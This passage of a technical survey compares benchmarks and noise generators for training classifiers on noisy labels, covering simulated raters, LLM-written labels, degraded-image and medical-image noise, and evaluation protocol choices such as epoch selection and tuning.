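Gu and colleagues attribute the reversal to where the errors fall. With two classes, the raters mostly mislabel ambiguous images near the decision boundary, and a network needs those images to place the boundary correctly. Random flips leave most of those images correctly labelled. With 100 classes, the raters confuse similar classes, so they may label a mammal as another mammal but hardly ever as a vehicle. These errors affect only the boundaries between similar classes, while uniform flipping spreads errors over all 99 wrong classes.

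This account combines an effect of the class with an effect of the image, and the two cannot be separated in the CIFAR-100 experiment. Class-dependent flips that follow the raters' confusion rates would also relabel mammals as other mammals. Gu and colleagues built such a control for the comparison with CIFAR-10H but did not train the five methods on it. The two-class results are easier to interpret because a wrong label can only be the other class. If the raters err about equally often on both classes, uniform flipping is already a matched control, and the lower accuracy must come from which images the raters mislabel.

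Rater noise also did more damage to plain training when one class was much larger than the other. Starting from ImageNet weights reduced the damage on CIFAR-10 and Cats vs Dogs, but not on PatchCamelyon, whose tissue scans look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Easy tasks lost more accuracy than hard ones. Gu and colleagues built three 20-class tasks from CIFAR-100, with clean accuracies of 79.9%, 65.2% and 55.4%, and the damage grew fastest on the easiest. Differences between datasets can therefore reflect their difficulty as much as the noise.

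### Using the identity of the annotator

With a simulated pool, we also know which rater produced each label. Gu and colleagues use this information in the Label Quality Model (LQM), a small network that predicts the clean label from the image, the noisy label and facts about the rater, such as its accuracy and the classes it often confuses. They train LQM on the 10% of images that have both a noisy and a clean label, then mix its predictions with the noisy labels to get training labels for all the images.

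On CIFAR-10 at 48% noise, LQM reached 73.4%, against 62.4% for plain training with the same clean labels. On CIFAR-100 at 25% noise, the gain was only 0.2 points. The gains on PatchCamelyon are hard to interpret. At 10% noise, LQM reached 80.0% and plain training reached 78.1%, but in the earlier comparison plain training had reached 82.1% without any clean labels. This 4.0-point difference between the two experiments is larger than LQM's 1.9-point gain.

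Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, generate labeler-dependent noise, in which the errors depend on who labels the image. Each annotator is a separate network that labels its own share of the images, and no image has more than one label. Each network learns from its own small training set, whereas Gu and colleagues' raters all train on the same half of the data. Separate training sets make the annotators more independent but use up data quickly. Dawson and Polikar found CIFAR-10 too small and used MNIST and SVHN, a large set of photographed house numbers. Their honest annotators had error rates of about 8% and 9%. Like Gu and colleagues, Dawson and Polikar could not set the noise rate precisely.

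They also add dishonest annotators, which always give the class their network ranks as second most likely. In one MNIST experiment, nine honest annotators each supplied 1,000 labels and a single dishonest one supplied up to 49,000. DivideMix, SEAL and PLC, which do not use the annotators' identities, all failed as the dishonest annotator's share of the labels grew. Dawson and Polikar instead train a model of each annotator, predict the label each would have given to every image, and combine the predictions. Each annotator then has one vote per image, however many labels they supplied, so a single dishonest annotator cannot outvote the other nine. This method still fails when most annotators are dishonest.

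The experiments have no uniform control, and deliberate sabotage is a much harsher condition than ordinary carelessness. Still, they identify information that standard benchmarks discard, namely who wrote each label. *REALM* (2026), which proposes a method for training language models on labels from several annotators, notes that noise-robust methods for language models usually ignore this information. It reports better results from estimating each annotator's reliability during training than from merging the labels beforehand.

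### Labels written by language models

Researchers now also use networks as annotators outside simulations, labeling text cheaply with large language models. The models' errors are real label noise, which researchers can compare with synthetic noise on the same data.

Ye, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, used several language models to label the 1,749 training sentences of SemEval, a nine-class task of identifying the relation between two things in a sentence. About half of the labels were wrong, and the synthetic controls also had 50% noise. The table gives accuracy over five runs. Each language model's label accuracy was measured on the test set.

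| Source of labels | Label accuracy | Plain training | Co-teaching | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flipping | 50% | 65.1 | 70.3 | 5.2 |
| Class-dependent (to the next class) | 50% | 41.0 | 43.9 | 2.9 |
| Generated instance-dependent | 50% | 59.8 | 67.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3-70b | 47.5% | 51.6 | 52.5 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 56.5% | 58.6 | 62.8 | 4.2 |
| Mixtral-8x22b | 42.7% | 49.3 | 50.5 | 1.2 |

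Across ten sets of labels from five language models, Co-teaching gained 1.2 points on average, less than a quarter of its gain under uniform flipping. GPT-4o's labels were the exception, with a gain of 4.2 points under both prompts. Standard deviations across runs range from 0.4 to 7.4 points for the results in the table. The controls match only the overall noise rate. Ye and colleagues found that the language models' accuracy differed widely between classes and that three of the models confused similar pairs of classes.

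A larger comparison covers ten datasets whose items are linked, such as scientific papers joined by citations. In *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) labelled the items with GPT-4o-mini, measured its error rate on each dataset, and applied uniform flipping at the same rate. GPT-4o-mini put the book *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under "Middle East" instead of "World", for example. The table shows six of the datasets, with the accuracy of GraphSAGE, a network that classifies an item from its own features and those of the items linked to it.

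| Dataset | Classes | Noise rate | Clean labels | Uniform flipping | GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 7 | 31% | 87.0 | 73.6 | 70.3 |
| WikiCS | 10 | 31% | 78.4 | 70.0 | 65.1 |
| History | 12 | 32% | 83.2 | 82.4 | 66.5 |
| Photo | 12 | 36% | 73.3 | 72.3 | 59.3 |
| Products | 44 | 30% | 81.6 | 76.5 | 65.5 |
| Cornell | 5 | 27% | 76.8 | 61.6 | 62.4 |

The model-written labels did more harm than uniform flips on nine of the ten datasets, all except Cornell. One of the nine was Products, with 44 classes, where Gu and colleagues' account would predict the opposite.

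Memorisation probably explains the difference. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 memorised random flips and lost a lot of accuracy. On the History dataset, 32% random flips lowered GraphSAGE's accuracy by only 0.8 points, so it behaved much like an ideal learner, which uniform flipping does not harm. Systematic errors still affect an ideal learner, because they change the most common label among similar items. With GPT-4o-mini as the annotator, GraphSAGE reached 66.5% on History, close to GPT-4o-mini's 67.8%, as if the network had learned to label books the way its annotator does. When Kim and colleagues repeated the labelling ten times, GPT-4o-mini tended to mislabel the same items each time, while the uniform flips fell on different items.

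Noisy-label methods helped little against these errors. Kim and colleagues tested seven general-purpose methods with GCN, another network for linked data, and tuned each one on the model-written labels. GCN with plain training averaged 51.6% over the ten datasets. Only two of the seven methods did better, each by a point or less. Co-teaching averaged 46.7%.

Better language models will make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be just as systematic. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates errors caused by ambiguity in the task, which are largely unavoidable, from a particular model's random errors, which better training can reduce. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) replaced labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo with labels from the newer GPT-5.4-mini. Its method, CANE, estimates a separate transition matrix for each cluster of similar items. With the newer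 labels, CANE still beat the competing method LoCLE in eight of ten comparisons, though only four of the margins exceeded LoCLE's variation between runs. This suggests that the errors still differ between clusters, but the evidence is indirect because CANE could be ahead for other reasons.

Label noise from an LLM depends on the prompt as well as the model. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) compared three sets of model-written labels per dataset for finding names in text. On NoiseBench, label quality ranged from 75.1 to 85.0 F1, and the mix of missed names, invented names and wrong types changed considerably with the prompt. A result on "LLM noise" therefore applies to the specific model and prompt that produced the labels.

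The same questions arise for images. *Human-Corrected Labels Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) labels images with vision-language models and asks people to correct only those on which the models disagree. This saves work but leaves any error that the models share. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. It also found that a language model was more accurate than crowd workers who lacked substantial training, and that people working with a model were more accurate than either. The paper warns that judging labels by agreement among models can build the biases of current networks into the benchmark.

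Few datasets let researchers compare model-written labels with human errors and random flips on the same examples. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) provides one for detecting statements that a given context does not support. It includes clean labels, labels from a language model, two sets of labels that draw on annotators who disagreed with the final answer, and a set of random flips. The annotator-based sets and the random flips all have 15% noise, so their results can be compared directly.

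## Generating noise from degraded images and for medical images

Simulated raters label ordinary images, and the experimenter gets more errors by training the raters less. Another method is to have competent networks label degraded images. Shadman Islam, Agustinus Kristiadi and Mostafa Milani do this in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* with a generator called CILN (corruption-induced label noise). The experimenter chooses the type of damage, such as blur or fog, and its severity, so the source of the errors is explicit.

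### From a degraded image to a label

1. Choose a kind of damage and a severity: mild, moderate or severe.
2. Apply it to every image in a cleanly labelled dataset.
3. Run several classifiers on the damaged version. For CIFAR-10 there are four: two convolutional networks, a vision transformer and CLIP.
4. Average their class probabilities. The average is the image's row of T(x).
5. For training methods that need a single label, pick one of the classifiers at random and keep its answer, as with simulated raters.

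The resulting mistakes often make visual sense. When a photograph of a dog loses contrast, the fur and snout fade, and the remaining silhouette looks like a black cat. A bird covered in random pixel noise can look like a frog among leaves.

Islam and colleagues applied 15 kinds of damage at three severities to make 45 noisy versions of CIFAR-10, each with 22,500 images and a noise rate between 8.3% and 75.0%. They also made 30 versions of MNIST and 15 of Adult, a tabular dataset whose values they removed or distorted. They compared training methods only on CIFAR-10.

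A method can train on either the damaged or the original images, but the test images are always undamaged. If it trains on the originals, a clear photograph of a dog may carry the label "cat" because of damage that does not appear in the training image.

Because the classifiers also make mistakes on undamaged images, an option called clean-start keeps only the images that every classifier labels correctly before the damage. With mild frost, this lowers the noise rate from 10.1% to 2.8%, so at least 72% of the errors in the full version are on images that some classifier already got wrong without frost. With moderate Gaussian noise (random changes to every pixel), the rate falls only from 49.2% to 44.7%, so the damage itself causes most of the errors. Clean-start isolates the effect of the damage, but it discards the naturally ambiguous images that a realistic benchmark needs most.

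### Measuring instance dependence

To measure instance dependence, Islam and colleagues use the squared distance, introduced with random projection, between an image's row of label probabilities, pᵢ, and the average row p̄ of its class. For N images, the measure is

(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − p̄ⱼ)².

In the running example, the rows for sharp cats (98% "cat") and blurred cats (62% "cat") each differ from the class average (80% "cat") by 0.18 for "cat" and 0.18 for "dog". The measure is therefore 0.18² + 0.18², or about 0.065, compared with zero for class-dependent noise.

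The measure is larger when the errors are more concentrated. Suppose a quarter of the cats are blurred, 80% of these get the label "dog", and every sharp cat keeps its label. The noise rate is again 20%, but the measure is 0.24.

All 45 versions of CIFAR-10 have a positive value. This means little, because the averaged probabilities of four networks are almost never identical for two photographs. The size of the value is more informative. For many kinds of damage, it rises with severity at first, then levels off or falls, because the classifiers give similar probabilities for all badly damaged images. The noise in a noisier dataset is therefore not always more instance-dependent.

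### Three methods on degraded-image noise

Islam and colleagues compared CILN with the CIFAR-10 datasets that Gu and colleagues made with simulated raters, choosing CILN versions with similar noise rates. The table shows test accuracy after training on undamaged images, averaged over three runs.

| Source of the errors | Noise rate | Instance dependence | Plain training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
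|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated raters | 10.8% | 0.088 | 84.4 | 85.6 | 69.2 |
| Frost, mild | 10.1% | 0.070 | 85.0 | 86.8 | 71.9 |
| Simulated raters | 19.4% | 0.121 | 79.1 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| Snow, moderate | 19.4% | 0.127 | 78.9 | 84.3 | 67.6 |
| Simulated raters | 47.8% | 0.152 | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| Contrast, severe | 47.3% | 0.140 | 59.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |
| Gaussian noise, moderate | 49.2% | 0.171 | 60.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
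| Pixelation, severe | 58.2% | 0.219 | 46.5 | 27.1 | 37.0 |
| Glass blur, moderate | 64.6% | 0.191 | 41.2 | 21.4 | 29.9 |

At noise rates of about 10% and 20%, Co-teaching ranks first, plain training second and DivideMix third with both generators, so the degraded images add no information about the ranking. At about 48%, Co-teaching is 2.5 points ahead of plain training with simulated raters and 15.7 points behind it with Gaussian noise. Plain training hardly changes, falling from 63.3% to 60.6%.

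Islam and colleagues call plain training comparatively stable. That holds for contrast and Gaussian noise, whose noise rates match the raters'. The two lowest rows have much higher noise rates, and plain training also does badly on them, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of the generator.

The reversal also occurs when the original images are unambiguous. In the clean-start version of the Gaussian setting, plain training reached 58.7% and Co-teaching 46.4%.

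### Attractor classes

Severely damaged images from many different classes tend to get the same wrong label, which Islam and colleagues call an attractor class. On CIFAR-10, images with pixel noise are often labelled "frog", and images that have lost contrast are often labelled "cat". On MNIST, digits with pixel damage tend to be mislabelled as 8, and rotated digits as 2.

With moderate Gaussian noise, the share of images labelled "frog" rises from 10% to about 32%. Only 24.1% of the images with that label really show frogs, so images of other objects mislabelled as "frog" make up about 24% of the dataset and half of all label errors. In the raters' labels, which have 47.8% noise, the most inflated class is "truck". It gains only 8 percentage points, and 38.8% of the images with that label really show trucks.

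A simple calculation suggests why the small-loss rule fails here. Suppose a network has so far learned only how common each label is, so it gives every image a 32% probability of "frog" and about 7.6% of each other class. Any image labelled "frog" then has a loss of −log 0.32, about 1.1, and any other image has a loss of about 2.6, whether its label is right or wrong. At a noise rate of 49%, Co-teaching keeps the 51% of images with the lowest losses. In this extreme case, it would keep every image labelled "frog". These images would make up about 63% of the selection, and three quarters of them would be mislabelled. Training on that selection would make the network give "frog" an even higher probability.

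The effect is weaker in practice because a real network learns something about the images before the selection tightens. Still, DivideMix needs the losses of correct and incorrect labels to form two separate groups, and Islam and colleagues report that they no longer do in the high-noise settings.

Their explanation is that a wrong label can match the damaged image, so a bird that now looks like a frog is easy to learn as a frog. This cannot fully explain the result, because Co-teaching did just as badly when trained on the undamaged bird images (44.9%) as on the damaged ones (44.7%). In both cases, the labels are concentrated in one class. Matching seems to matter when the loss of contrast is severe, since Co-teaching reached 42.8% when trained on undamaged images and 22.1% when trained on damaged ones. But part of that drop comes from training on grey images and testing on normal ones,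 since plain training also fell, from 59.1% to 51.4%.

The measure of instance dependence does not predict the collapse in Co-teaching's accuracy. Labels generated from images with severe loss of contrast have a lower value than the raters' labels at the same noise rate (0.140 against 0.152), yet Co-teaching's accuracy is 23 points lower on them. An excess of one label is a property of the average transition matrix, so class-dependent noise can reproduce it by turning a fixed share of every class into "frog". Islam and colleagues did not include such a matched control. Their experiment shows that the ranking of algorithms can reverse between two datasets with the same noise rate, but not that dependence on the individual image is the reason.

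### Weak points of the comparison

DivideMix's results are hard to believe. At 10.8% noise it scores 69.2%, 15 points below plain training. In the comparison by Garg and colleagues, it reached 93% on CIFAR-10 with random-projection noise at 50%. That dataset had about 25,000 correct labels, compared with about 20,000 in the one with 10.8% noise. The 25,000 mislabelled images in the earlier experiment also helped as unlabelled data, but they are unlikely to account for the 24-point difference.

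An undertuned implementation is the more likely cause of DivideMix's poor results. Li and colleagues trained DivideMix for 300 epochs and used a small validation set to choose the weight of its loss on unlabelled images. The CILN paper does not report the network, the training length or the settings for any of the three methods. DivideMix also trails plain training in every row of the table, including the rows with simulated raters, so its poor results at high noise are not evidence of a weakness that appears only with degraded images.

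The results for co-teaching and plain training are more reliable. At the highest noise rate, the two methods scored 65.8% and 63.3% on the raters' labels, compared with the 63.4% and 60.1% that Gu and colleagues had published. The case for a reversal therefore depends on one noisy-label method and a few high-noise settings.

Islam and colleagues also report that their labels are closer to the human labels in CIFAR-10H than the raters' labels are. At high noise, the total variation distance is 0.507 for moderate Gaussian noise and 0.742 for the raters, but these two numbers appear to use different reference labels. Gu and colleagues published the same distances for the raters, down to the margins of error, after multiplying the human errors until the human labels were as noisy as the raters'. The 0.742 cannot be a distance to the original human labels, because those are wrong only 4.8% of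 the time and labels with 52.4% errors can be at most about 0.57 away from them.

The distances for CILN appear to be distances to the original human labels. In the ten full versions for which the paper lists exact values, the distance is 0.7 to 3.5 percentage points above the noise rate, as it would be if the reference labels were almost error-free. The comparison therefore mostly reflects the amount of noise, so it is unsurprising that the ten versions the paper ranks closest to human labels all have mild damage.

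The attractor classes also depend on the classifiers. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that another pool of classifiers might favour other classes, and that CIFAR-10H cannot show how people would label severely damaged images. A person may well still recognise a ship in a grainy photograph. CILN is most useful as a stress test for methods that assume a roughly even spread of labels.

### A generator for medical images

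Labelling medical images takes expert knowledge, and experts often disagree. In LNMBench, Ma and colleagues compare plain training with ten noisy-label methods on seven medical datasets. Some datasets contain errors from clinical practice. They add errors to the others by uniform flipping and with their own generator, which works like random projection except that a network trained on the clean test set supplies the wrong labels. For each training image, the generator removes the true class from the network's probabilities and rescales the rest to set each wrong class's share of the errors.

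The first two columns of this table are invented, for two photographs of melanoma with a flip rate of 20%.

| Photograph | Network's probabilities | Shares of the errors | Label probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | melanoma 50%, mole 40%, keratosis 10% | mole 80%, keratosis 20% | melanoma 80%, mole 16%, keratosis 4% |
| Obvious | melanoma 98%, mole 1.6%, keratosis 0.4% | mole 80%, keratosis 20% | melanoma 80%, mole 16%, keratosis 4% |

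The generator removes the true class from the network's predictions, which discards how certain the network was. Two photographs can therefore have the same label probabilities even if the network is unsure about one and almost certain about the other. The image affects only which wrong label is likely, although Ma and colleagues describe the generator as using the model's predictions and uncertainty.

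Training the network on the test set is also questionable, since the same images later measure each method's accuracy. The test set affects training only indirectly, because the network only decides which wrong label a training image gets. Training the network on a held-out part of the training data would avoid this problem. For DermaMNIST, the test set has only 2,005 images of skin lesions in seven classes, so the network may imitate a dermatologist poorly.

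### Rankings under generated and clinical errors

The main synthetic test uses PathMNIST, which has 89,996 training images of tissue from colorectal cancer slides in nine classes of roughly equal size. Three other datasets contain real labelling errors. DRTiD and Kaggle DR+ both consist of retinal photographs. DRTiD has 1,600 training images labelled by community health workers and uses expert consensus as the ground truth. CheXpert contains chest X-rays labelled by software from radiologists' reports, so its errors are not purely human.

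The table shows average accuracy over the last five epochs for seven of the eleven training methods. SCE adds a reversed version of cross-entropy that tolerates wrong labels better. CDR updates only the network weights it identifies as important for learning correct labels. VolMinNet estimates one transition matrix during training, without anchor points. DISC sorts images into clean, hard and relabelled groups by comparing the network's confidence on two altered views of each image.

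| Method | PathMNIST, uniform 20% | PathMNIST, generated 20% | PathMNIST, generated 50% | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 84.01 | 86.00 | 56.54 | 46.36 | 65.59 | 37.08 |
| SCE | 90.94 | 87.37 | 56.23 | 56.01 | 65.86 | 40.46 |
| CDR | 89.73 | 89.25 | 59.10 | 50.78 | 67.93 | 37.96 |
| VolMinNet | 88.01 | 84.63 | 54.03 | 47.51 | 54.19 | 28.61 |
| Co-teaching | 89.63 | 90.49 | 86.54 | 38.25 | 62.35 | 35.33 |
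| DISC | 87.76 | 87.98 | 82.11 | 45.22 | 54.00 | 31.39 |
| DivideMix | 91.39 | 90.33 | 82.35 | 41.09 | 54.00 | 21.17 |

At a 20% noise rate, switching from uniform to generated noise changes the ranking moderately. VolMinNet goes from 4.0 points above plain training to 1.4 below it, as expected for a method that assumes a single transition matrix. SCE drops from third to seventh among the eleven methods. DivideMix and Co-teaching+ (not in the table) stay in the top three.

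At 50% generated noise, Co-teaching is 30 points ahead of plain training. With CILN, at almost the same noise rate, it was about 16 points behind, although researchers call both kinds of noise instance-dependent. The medical generator mislabels obvious images as often as ambiguous ones, and most correct labels have low losses. Ma and colleagues found that at 50% noise Co-teaching kept nearly all the correctly labelled images and few wrong ones. A small-loss rule alone is not enough, however. JoCoR, which trains two networks to agree on low-loss images, reached only 54.49%, below plain training.

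The ranking of the methods changes again on the three clinical datasets. On all three, Co-teaching, DISC and DivideMix do worse than plain training, while SCE and CDR do better, though sometimes by less than a point. Averaged over the datasets for each kind of noise, the two best methods are Co-teaching+ and DivideMix for uniform flipping, Co-teaching and CoDis (another method that trains two networks) for generated noise, and SCE and CDR for clinical errors.

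Besides different noise, the clinical datasets have different images and very unequal classes, and DRTiD has less than 2% as many training images as PathMNIST. Ma and colleagues also kept the optimiser and learning rate from each method's original paper, which may not suit retinal photographs. They don't report the noise rate that Co-teaching used on the clinical data. The results also depend on how the epoch is chosen. When it is chosen using a noisy validation set, plain training reaches 59.36% on DRTiD, higher than any of the ten noisy-label methods.

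The benchmark also includes 90% noise, where ranking the methods means little. With nine classes, uniform flipping at a rate of 88.9% removes all information from the labels, and beyond that point the correct label is rarer than each wrong one. At 90% uniform noise on PathMNIST, all eleven methods ended with accuracies between 1.6% and 10.8%, below the 11.1% expected from guessing. This suggests that the networks learned the labels they were given and that no method could have recovered the correct ones.

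### Rare classes and the small-loss rule

DermaMNIST has unequal classes, but its label errors come from the generator, so it separates the effect of unequal classes from the effect of clinical errors. At 20% noise, Co-teaching reached 73.08% and plain training reached 79.97%. At 50% noise, Co-teaching reached 65.65% and plain training reached 55.43%. The dataset and the generator were the same at both noise rates, so the change in noise rate alone reversed the order.

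Ma and colleagues looked at which images Co-teaching selected at 20% noise. It kept almost every correctly labelled image of the largest class. For two small classes, it discarded all the correctly labelled images early in training, and its accuracy on those classes was zero. Correctly labelled images of these two classes had higher losses than most of the wrongly labelled images in the dataset.

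The arithmetic is the same as for attractor classes. If one class has 60% of the labels and another has 2%, a network that predicts only these frequencies has a loss of 0.5 on every image with the common label and 3.9 on every image with the rare one. The noise creates the imbalance in CILN, whereas DermaMNIST is imbalanced before any labels are changed. In both cases the small-loss rule favors images with the common label, whether or not that label is correct.

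To test the effect of imbalance more directly, Ma and colleagues removed images from PathMNIST until the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. At 50% generated noise, Co-teaching's lead over plain training fell from 30.0 points to 15.8. At 20% it still led overall but did worse than plain training on the rare classes, whereas it had beaten plain training on every class of the balanced dataset. The imbalanced dataset is also smaller, which may account for part of the change.

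A correct label can have a high loss because of rarity, but also because the image is hard to learn, as Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*. A low threshold on the loss then misses many of these correct labels, and a high one admits many wrong labels. Their method instead tracks the network's confidence during training. It treats a label as probably correct if confidence in it keeps growing relative to every other class, even while the loss is still high.

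Ma and colleagues propose MedSSL, a set of changes to methods such as DISC and DivideMix. The penalty on confident predictions during warm-up slows the learning of rare classes, so MedSSL replaces it with label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less certain labels. It adds SCE's reversed loss on the images selected as clean. It also gives each class its own selection threshold, so that rare classes do not have to reach the same confidence as common ones. The printed threshold formula swaps the limits intended for the largest and smallest classes, presumably through a slip in notation.

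On DRTiD, MedSSL's changes raised DivideMix from 41.09% to 50.73% and DISC from 45.22% to 57.18%. The modified DISC had the highest last-epoch accuracy on all three clinical datasets, but it led the best unmodified method by only 1.2, 0.5 and 0.3 points, and the runs varied by about that much or more. The large gains over the original versions suggest that unequal class sizes caused much of their failure on clinical data. However, MedSSL changes three things at once, and the reversed loss would help against wrong labels even if the classes were the same size.

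## Protocol choices and simple baselines that change a ranking

Unequal class sizes can reverse a ranking even when the noise generator stays the same. So can choices unrelated to the data, such as the network, the epoch at which researchers measure accuracy, and the labels they use for tuning. For plain training on CIFAR-10 with 40% "instance-dependent" noise, Xia and colleagues reported an accuracy of 49.84%, while Chen and colleagues reported 75.68%. The two experiments have little in common beyond the dataset and the stated noise type and rate.

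| | Xia and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noise generator | random projection | confusion of a trained network |
| Network | ResNet-34 | Wide ResNet 28×10 |
| Data augmentation | none | random flips and crops |
| Training length | 100 epochs | 150 epochs |
| Model tested | chosen on noisy validation labels | last epoch |
| Runs | 5 | 3 |
| Plain training | 49.84 | 75.68 |
| Forward | 47.17 | 71.12 |
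| DMI | 51.23 | 77.81 |
| Co-teaching | 49.25 | 78.72 |

It is impossible to tell from these numbers which generator makes the harder noise. The gap is already 16.8 points at a nominal noise rate of 10% (74.49% against 91.25%), where at most about one label in eight is wrong, so much of it probably comes from the network and the augmentation. At 40%, plain training in the second experiment is 17 points ahead of the best method in the first.

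The ranking also differs, with Co-teaching third of the four methods in one column and first in the other. The generator could be responsible, but so could any other difference in the table. Augmentation needs particular care because some methods include their own. DivideMix, for example, trains on blends of images, so part of its lead over a baseline without augmentation may be unrelated to label noise.

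### The epoch at which accuracy counts

Ma and colleagues reran ten noisy-label methods and plain training under one protocol. For each method, they recorded the best test accuracy at any epoch, the test accuracy at the epoch with the highest accuracy on a noisy validation set, and the average accuracy over the last epochs. The table shows five of the eleven methods on the PathMNIST tissue images with 50% generated noise.

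| Method | Best epoch | Epoch chosen on noisy labels | Last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 76.63 | 76.34 | 56.54 |
| SCE | 90.36 | 90.35 | 56.23 |
| Co-teaching | 91.93 | 89.63 | 86.54 |
| CoDis | 91.84 | 87.72 | 86.07 |
| DivideMix | 92.29 | 88.38 | 82.35 |

Each column has a different winner, but the leads are small compared with the variation between runs, so first place means little. The changes in rank of SCE, a robust loss, are much too large to be chance. Among all eleven methods, SCE ranks fourth by its best epoch, first by the epoch chosen on noisy labels, and eighth at the end of training. It evidently delays memorisation without preventing it, so it needs a good stopping rule, while Co-teaching depends much less on when training stops.

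At 20% noise, whether Co-teaching outperforms plain training depends on how the evaluated epoch is chosen. Co-teaching leads by 4.5 points at the end of training (90.49% against 86.00%) but trails by 3.1 points when the epoch is chosen using noisy validation labels (90.34% against 93.39%), although its results in the second comparison vary by 3.3 points between runs.

Reporting accuracy at the best epoch requires clean test labels, which someone with a noisy dataset does not have. It also favours methods whose accuracy swings widely during training. Accuracy at the last epoch shows whether a method resists memorisation without early stopping, but it understates the accuracy of methods that a user would stop early. The middle column is closest to what a user could achieve.

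### Tuning on clean or noisy labels

Choosing an epoch by accuracy on noisy validation labels works only if better classifiers agree with those labels more often. With K classes and uniform flipping, they do as long as the noise rate is below (K − 1) / K, where the labels carry no information. However, the noise shrinks the differences between classifiers' scores. With ten classes and 40% noise, classifiers with true accuracies of 90% and 80% agree with 54.4% and 48.9% of the noisy labels. A one-point difference in true accuracy becomes about 0.6 points, while the standard error of each score on 5,000 validation images is about 0.7 points.

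*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) gives a theoretical case for noisy validation sets and notes that many CIFAR-10 experiments tune their settings on the 10,000 clean images. A later method, *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025), adds experimental support from label-correction tests on CIFAR-10, in which a noisy validation set did about as well as 1,500 to 3,000 additional clean images.

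The argument fails when label errors are systematic. In the earlier example of 1,000 cats, annotators called 200 of the 250 blurred ones dogs. A classifier that calls every blurred cat a dog agrees with 950 of the labels but is right about only 750 of the cats. A classifier that recognises every cat agrees with 800 labels. Tuning on these labels therefore favours settings that lead a classifier to learn the annotators' mistakes.

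*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) reports a case on CIFAR-10H in which noisy validation labels reversed the ranking of two classifiers. On the noisy labels, a classifier with self-supervised pretraining scored 46.5% and one trained with Co-teaching scored 45.9%, but their true accuracies were 65.8% and 69.9%.

Clean validation labels can help one method much more than another. On Clothing1M, Xia and colleagues used only noisy labels for training and model selection, while Chen and colleagues selected models on 14,000 clean images. Plain training scored about the same in both experiments (68.88% and 69.07%), but Co-teaching scored 60.15% in the first, 8.7 points below plain training, and 70.15% in the second, 1.1 points above it. Batch sizes and learning rates also differed, so validation may not explain the whole change. In *When does Privileged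 Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023), most methods also improved when clean labels guided tuning and early stopping, though the paper's main conclusions stayed the same.

Uneven tuning causes similar reversals. *crowd-hpo* (Herde, Lührs and colleagues, 2025) studied methods that learn from several annotators' labels and use each annotator's identity. On a set of news articles, the method ranked first with default settings fell to fifth after the researchers tuned every method on clean labels, and the ninth rose to first. Of the 15 earlier comparisons they reviewed, nine did no systematic tuning and only two tuned every method on every dataset. None clearly tuned on noisy labels, which is the only option for most users.

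Herde and colleagues then tested 13 methods on 35 datasets with real crowd labels and found that suitable criteria computed from noisy labels alone could select good settings. This is an easier case than the usual benchmark, though, because several people may have labelled the same image, which exposes some of the errors. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) reports a similar problem in research on finding wrong labels, where most studies compare a new algorithm with only one or two others and tune them unevenly.

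### The noise rate as a hint

Co-teaching requires the noise rate as an input, while plain training does not. Xia and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both list this requirement as a weakness of small-loss methods.

Suppose 40% of labels are wrong and Co-teaching is given a noise rate of 20%. It then keeps 80% of the images, but only 60% of all images have correct labels, so at least a quarter of those it keeps are mislabelled even if it ranks every image perfectly. If it is given a noise rate of 60%, it keeps only 40% of the images and so discards at least a third of the correctly labelled ones.

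A benchmark's nominal noise rate can also differ widely from the share of labels that are actually wrong. Giving an algorithm the nominal rate may therefore hurt its performance, and giving it the true rate provides information that no user has. A fair experiment would make each method estimate the rate from the noisy data.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Many published comparisons repeat each experiment three times. Suppose two methods' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs. After three runs of each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.4 points. A one-point lead is 2.4 standard errors, below the 2.8 that the usual 5% significance test requires with so few runs. Detecting a half-point lead 80% of the time would take about 16 runs of each method.

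Repeated runs must also vary the noisy labels. Repeated training on one file of noisy labels measures the effect of random starting weights and batch order, but a new draw of the noise could favour another method.

### When ignoring the noise is nearly optimal

A comparison also needs a strong baseline. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) argue that training as if the labels were clean should count as one, even under instance-dependent noise. Their argument uses what they call relative signal strength, which measures how much of the correct class's lead remains after the noise is added.

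For an image x, let pⱼ be the probability that its clean label is class j, and qⱼ the probability that its noisy label is class j. The relative signal strength is

M(x) = minⱼ (maxᵢ qᵢ − qⱼ) / (maxᵢ pᵢ − pⱼ),

where 0/0 counts as infinity. The numerator is the lead of the most likely noisy class over class j, and the denominator is the same lead among the clean probabilities. Taking the minimum over j picks the rival class that gains most from the noise.

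In the running example, a sharp cat is certainly a cat and is labeled "cat" 98% of the time and "dog" 2%, so its signal is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. A blurred cat labeled "cat" 62% of the time and "dog" 38% has a signal of 0.24. If annotators call the blurred cat a dog 80% of the time, "dog" is the most likely noisy class and the signal is 0. Under uniform flipping, the signal is 1 − τK / (K − 1) for every image, which is 0.56 with ten classes (K = 10) and 40% noise (τ = 0.4).

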